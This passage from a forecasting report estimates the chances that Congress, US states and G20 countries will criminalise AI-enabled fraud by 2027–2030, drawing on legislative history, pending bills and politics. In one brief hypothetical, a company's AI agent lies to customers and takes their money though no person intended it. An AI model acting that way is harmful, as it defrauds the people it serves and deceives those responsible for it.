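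The same test applies to all three. The law must carry a criminal penalty, and it must name AI or describe synthetic media made to pass as real. It must also cover a swindler who uses a fake to take money from someone other than the person imitated. New Hampshire's offence does not meet this last requirement. The main forecasts count penalty enhancements as well as new crimes, but each also has a separate figure for new crimes alone.

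| Wording of the law | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Higher maximum fine for wire fraud committed with AI | Yes, as an enhancement |
| Longer sentence for any crime committed with AI | Yes, as an enhancement, because it applies to fraud |
| New crime of using a realistic computer-generated likeness to defraud | Yes, as an offence, even if the text never mentions AI |
| Fraud "by any electronic means" | No |
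| Deepfakes added to the definitions in an existing identity theft law | No, because this creates neither a new crime nor a heavier sentence |
| Ban on AI robocalls, with civil fines only | No |
| Deepfake offence limited to elections or sexual images | No |
| Order to an agency to write a strategy on AI fraud | No |

A qualifying section inside a budget or defence bill counts. The bill-tracking site GovTrack treats a bill as enacted through another measure when about a third of its provisions appear in that measure, according to Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law*. That label alone would not settle the federal question, because Congress might have dropped the criminal section.

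A bill counts from the day it becomes law. This could decide a close case, since presidents often sign bills in the year after Congress passes them if they pass near year-end. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists several laws from the 2025 session that were approved in January 2026. A bill that Congress passes in December 2028 and the president signs in January 2029 would miss the 2028 deadline.

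### The chance of a federal law

The nine past methods give a rate of 5.2% a year, which implies a 19% chance of a federal law by the end of 2030. Four adjustments raise the rate to 12.8%.

| Step | Yearly chance after this step |
|---|---|
| Rate from nine past methods | 5.2% |
| Members have already introduced bills (averaged with a rate of 12.2%) | 8.7% |
| Enhancements count as well as offences (× 1.4) | 12.2% |
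| AI is a major political issue (× 1.5) | 18.2% |
| Existing law covers nearly all the conduct (× 0.7) | 12.8% |

The 12.2% in the second step is the annual rate at which Congress has passed laws once someone has introduced a bill. Mail fraud, wire fraud, computer intrusion, identity theft and deepfakes took a combined 18 years from first bill to law. Phishing adds 22 years without a law, and AI fraud adds about one more, so the rate is 5 laws ÷ 41 years. This is probably too high, because the sample omits bills that failed and were forgotten. Averaging it with the original rate is a rough correction.

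Penalty enhancements matter because some pending bills propose them. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists four bills that come close to meeting the test. Two are the AI Fraud Accountability Act and the AI Fraud Deterrence Act. Of the others, the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act would ban using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud, and the QUIET Act would increase penalties for some AI impersonation by phone or text. These last two would count only if the final text made the conduct a crime or raised a criminal penalty for fraud.

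Voters' interest in AI is the main reason to expect Congress to move faster than it has before. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls from the November 2026 midterms in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Neither result is about fraud, so the multiplier is only 1.5.

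Loss figures add to the pressure to legislate. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the committee's chairman said that Americans over 60 had lost $7.7 billion to scams in 2025, according to IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026). That total covers scams of every kind, with or without AI. Legislators passed computer crime laws based on worse statistics, so the lack of a separate figure for AI fraud probably won't hold Congress back much.

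The last step lowers the rate because Congress has passed no dedicated offence for crypto fraud or phishing, which existing law also mostly covers.

At 12.8% a year, the chance of a law is 13% by the end of 2027, 23% by the end of 2028 and 41% by the end of 2030. But Congress does not enact laws at an even rate. The 118th Congress had enacted 106 by late October 2024, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows* (2024), and 137 by mid-December, according to Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive*. TribLive gives its final total as 274, so it enacted half of its laws in the last few weeks.

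The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, as UCF's *Bills and Resolutions in Congress* explains in a guide to the process. Supporters of the AI fraud bills will have to introduce them again. That makes 2027 less promising than the constant rate implies, and late 2028 more so. The final forecasts are therefore:

- **By the end of 2027:** 8% (6% for a new offence)
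- **By the end of 2028:** 24% (17% for a new offence)
- **By the end of 2030:** 40% (30% for a new offence)

The 2027 figure includes about one percentage point for the chance of a late addition to a bill in the current Congress. The National Archives' *Public Laws* lists laws from the 2026 session up to 23 November, and none has AI or deepfakes in its title.

Halving the final yearly rate would lower the 2030 forecast to 23%, and doubling it would raise the forecast to about 65%.

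### How often bills pass

Passage rates suggest a lower probability. The 118th Congress enacted 274 of nearly 19,000 bills, or about 1.4%. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* finds that more bills now become law inside larger bills than on their own, so the true success rate is at least double, or about 3%. If four bills were reintroduced in each of the next two Congresses, each with an independent 3% chance each time, the chance of at least one becoming law by the end of 2030 would be 22%.

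The passage rate for all bills is well below 40%, but the average bill is a poor comparison. Thousands of bills have one sponsor and no prospect of a hearing, whereas the AI Fraud Accountability Act has sponsors from both parties and versions in both chambers. But the four bills overlap and would probably succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent overstates the chance that at least one passes. The low passage rates are a good reason not to forecast above 40%.

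Once a bill gets out of committee, its chances are much better. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) followed Senate bills that got past committee in three Congresses.

| Congress | Became law alone | Became law inside another bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2019) | 24% | 7% | 31% |
| 116th (2019–2021) | 21% | 10% | 31% |
| 117th (2021–2023) | 29% | 18% | 47% |

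The number of bills that became law as part of other bills rose from 36 to 102 over the period. A short section on AI fraud would fit easily into a large bill on defence or spending.

The AI fraud bills have not yet cleared committee. Steptoe's tracker listed all four as "introduced" in August 2026. A bill with that label may have advanced further, because the tracker also applied it to the NO FAKES Act, apparently the bill that a Senate committee had approved two months earlier, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The House version of the *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026) went to four committees, any of which could delay it.

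Congress also passes fewer laws than it did when it created wire fraud. Roll Call reports averages of about 828 laws per two-year Congress in the 1950s and 355 in recent ones. The forecast does not adjust for this decline because laws have become much longer and can include more unrelated provisions.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era*, 2026), so President Trump will face a Congress controlled by the opposing party for the rest of his term. Volden and Wiseman found that divided government modestly reduces bills' chances. In the 116th Congress, when different parties controlled the two chambers, 61% of House bills that reached the Senate died without any action there, compared with 56% in each of the other two Congresses. In 2027, one party will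 control both chambers.

The remaining obstacles are the veto and the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, according to a letter by Senator John Hickenlooper (2026), so they would need at least four Republican votes.

Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that AI legislation will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. The risk of a veto matters less for a fraud law, which would punish fraudsters and need not impose anything on AI companies. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and his administration has proposed equipping law enforcement to deal with AI-enabled impersonation.

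Neglect may hinder an AI fraud law more than opposition does. In his letter, Hickenlooper asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to commit to priorities on AI. The letter mentions independent testing of AI systems, cyberattacks, biological risks and a possible ban on AI that improves itself, but not fraud. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) describes it as focusing on safety evaluations, developers' liability, data centre costs and export controls.

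### How many states

New Jersey and Pennsylvania already meet the test. Washington's 2025 deepfake law may meet it too, and a search of all fifty criminal codes would probably find others, so the forecast assumes that five states will meet it by the end of 2026. That leaves 45 states and two years of legislative sessions. If a fixed share of the remaining states passes a qualifying law each year, the number of new laws is 45 × (1 − (1 − share)²).

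The best starting rate is the 10% a year at which states first adopted computer crime laws. It gives 8.6 new laws, for a total of about 14. Three adjustments then nearly cancel out:

- States have finished statutes to copy and worried voters, which raises the rate by 30%, to 13%.
- An AI fraud offence adds less to existing law than a ban on unauthorised access did, which cuts the rate by a fifth, to 10.4%.
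- Congress might override state AI laws, which cuts it by another twentieth, to 9.9%.

The forecast stays at 14 states, with an 80% chance that the number falls between 8 and 26. The forecast for new crimes alone is 12 states. The range is wide partly because the starting count is uncertain, and partly because many states sometimes act within a short time, as they did on identity theft in 1999.

States also pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does. Quorum's *State legislatures versus Congress* puts the state average at about 26%, nearly five times the federal rate. That implies a federal rate of around 5%, well above the 1.4% calculated above, so Quorum must be counting differently. The historical state rate already reflects the states' higher passage rate, so the forecast makes no further adjustment for it.

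### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal pre-emption means that Congress overrides state law on a subject. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 to block enforcement of state AI laws. The president followed in December with an executive order that relied on threats of litigation and leverage over broadband funding.

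Neither of the main 2026 proposals to override state AI laws seems aimed at fraud offences. In March the White House recommended that Congress override certain state AI laws but exempt those on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would override laws related to AI development. A law against defrauding people with a cloned voice regulates the use of the software rather than its development, so it should survive.

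The NO FAKES Act is a less obvious risk. According to Steptoe's summary, it would override state laws on digital replicas, except for causes of action that existed by 2 January 2025. New Jersey and Pennsylvania passed their laws after that date. "Causes of action" usually means civil claims, so criminal offences are probably safe, but a defendant could argue that the Act overrides them too.

The midterms also made a broad federal override of state laws less likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) predicts that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

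### How many G20 countries

Italy is the only G20 country known to meet the test so far, because its aggravating circumstance for the use of AI can apply to fraud. Taiwan and Peru are not members. The end of 2030 is 5.3 years after Italy passed its law, so a natural comparison is how many G20 countries had earlier kinds of law 5.3 years after the first of them acted:

- **Computer intrusion:** five (the United States, Canada, West Germany, France and Australia)
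- **Deepfakes outside fraud:** three (South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States)
- **Identity theft:** one (the United States)
- **Crypto fraud:** one (Brazil), though only four years have passed

These counts average 2.5 countries. The forecast adds 0.5 because they are minimums, and other members may also have had laws. It adds another 1 because enhancements count too and are easier to write than new offences. The forecast is therefore four countries, with an 80% chance of between two and eight. For new offences alone, it is three, but that depends on how Italian courts interpret Italy's deepfake offence.

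Some large members, such as China and Britain, will probably stay out, because they have so far relied on existing fraud law.

### Changing the reference class

The forecasts would look quite different if they relied on a single past case.

| Reference class | Federal law by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | States, end of 2028 | G20 countries, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
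| Wire fraud | 3% | 6% | 12% | 7 | No estimate |
| Computer intrusion | 6% | 11% | 20% | 14 | 5 |
| Identity theft | 16% | 29% | 49% | 25 | 1 |
| Crypto fraud | Under 7% | Under 13% | Under 24% | 5 | 1 |
| Deepfakes outside fraud | 13% | 24% | 42% | 15 | 3 |
| **Adjusted forecast** | **8%** | **24%** | **40%** | **14** | **4** |

In the federal columns, the yearly rate is one divided by the number of years Congress took to create the offence. For wire fraud, that is 32 years, counted from the start of commercial radio. Congress has gone 15 years without creating a crypto fraud offence, so the rate for crypto fraud is at most one-fifteenth.

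For the states, the wire fraud row uses the rate at which false-telegram laws spread in the 1860s, about 2% a year. The crypto row assumes that states, like Congress, pass nothing more. The deepfake row uses a count of 30 states with laws on deceptive AI election advertising by July 2026, from IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026). That count may include civil laws, in which case criminal laws spread more slowly than it suggests.

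The choice of comparison matters most for the federal question, where the 2030 figure ranges from 12% to 49%. Deepfakes involve the same technology and much of the same statutory wording, which favours the higher figures. Crypto fraud is the better legal match, because older offences already covered most of it. The adjusted forecast is close to the deepfake row mainly because AI is so prominent an issue. If that attention fades, the crypto row will probably be the better guide.

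### The case for a faster law

A fraud law may be the easiest AI law for the two parties to agree on. Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by September 2026 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). After an election in which AI mattered to so many voters, members of both parties will want to show that they have acted on it. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to set guardrails quickly. A law against cloned-voice scams has sympathetic victims and places little burden on AI companies, and its drafters have borrowed its definitions from a law that Trump signed. Someone persuaded by this could reasonably put the chance of such a law passing by the end of 2028 at 45%.

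A notorious case could also speed up legislation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law eleven months after two victims' families appealed for federal action at a hearing. At the July 2026 hearing, Deborah Del Mastro described a five-and-a-half-hour ordeal in which scammers cloned her daughter's voice. If a law followed after the same interval, it would be enacted by the end of June 2027. But the legislation proposed at her hearing was for a national anti-scam strategy and stronger safeguards, according to IANS's *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026).

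A failed prosecution would have a stronger effect, but the wire fraud statute makes one unlikely in a cloned-voice case. The law is more likely to fall short on intent. Suppose a company's AI agent lies to customers and takes their money, though nobody at the company meant it to. Prosecutors might be unable to prove that any person intended to defraud, and a court could not supply the missing element, just as Virginia's could not in Lund's case. Such an acquittal might double the yearly rate.

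### The case for a slower law

Congress can respond to AI fraud without creating a new crime, and so far it seems to prefer that. In May 2026 a House committee approved several financial fraud bills, including one that would direct agencies to write a strategy on AI-powered fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026). Such a bill lets members say they have acted, and prosecutors are not complaining that they lose cases.

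Like AI fraud, phishing was new, frightening and widely understood, but the Senate bills against it failed. The AI fraud bills could fail too if the leadership spends 2027 and 2028 on catastrophic risks, jobs and data centres. On that view, a probability of 8% by the end of 2028 is more realistic than 24%.

### What should change the estimates

- **A Senate committee approves a qualifying bill in 2027.** The chance of a federal law by the end of 2028 should rise from 24% to about 45%. The Senate bills that Volden and Wiseman followed past committee became law about 36% of the time, and the other bills would still have some chance.
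- **Both chambers pass a defence or spending bill with a qualifying section.** The chance should rise to about 80%, because negotiators can still remove the section.
- **No qualifying bill has left committee by the middle of 2028.** The forecast for the end of 2028 should fall to about 7%, and for 2030 to about 25%.
- **Fewer than three more states act in 2027.** The state forecast should fall to about nine. If more than ten act, it should rise above 20.
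- **Congress overrides state AI laws without an exception for fraud.** The state count would probably stop near its level at that date.
- **Two more G20 countries pass qualifying laws by the end of 2027.** The G20 forecast should rise to about six.
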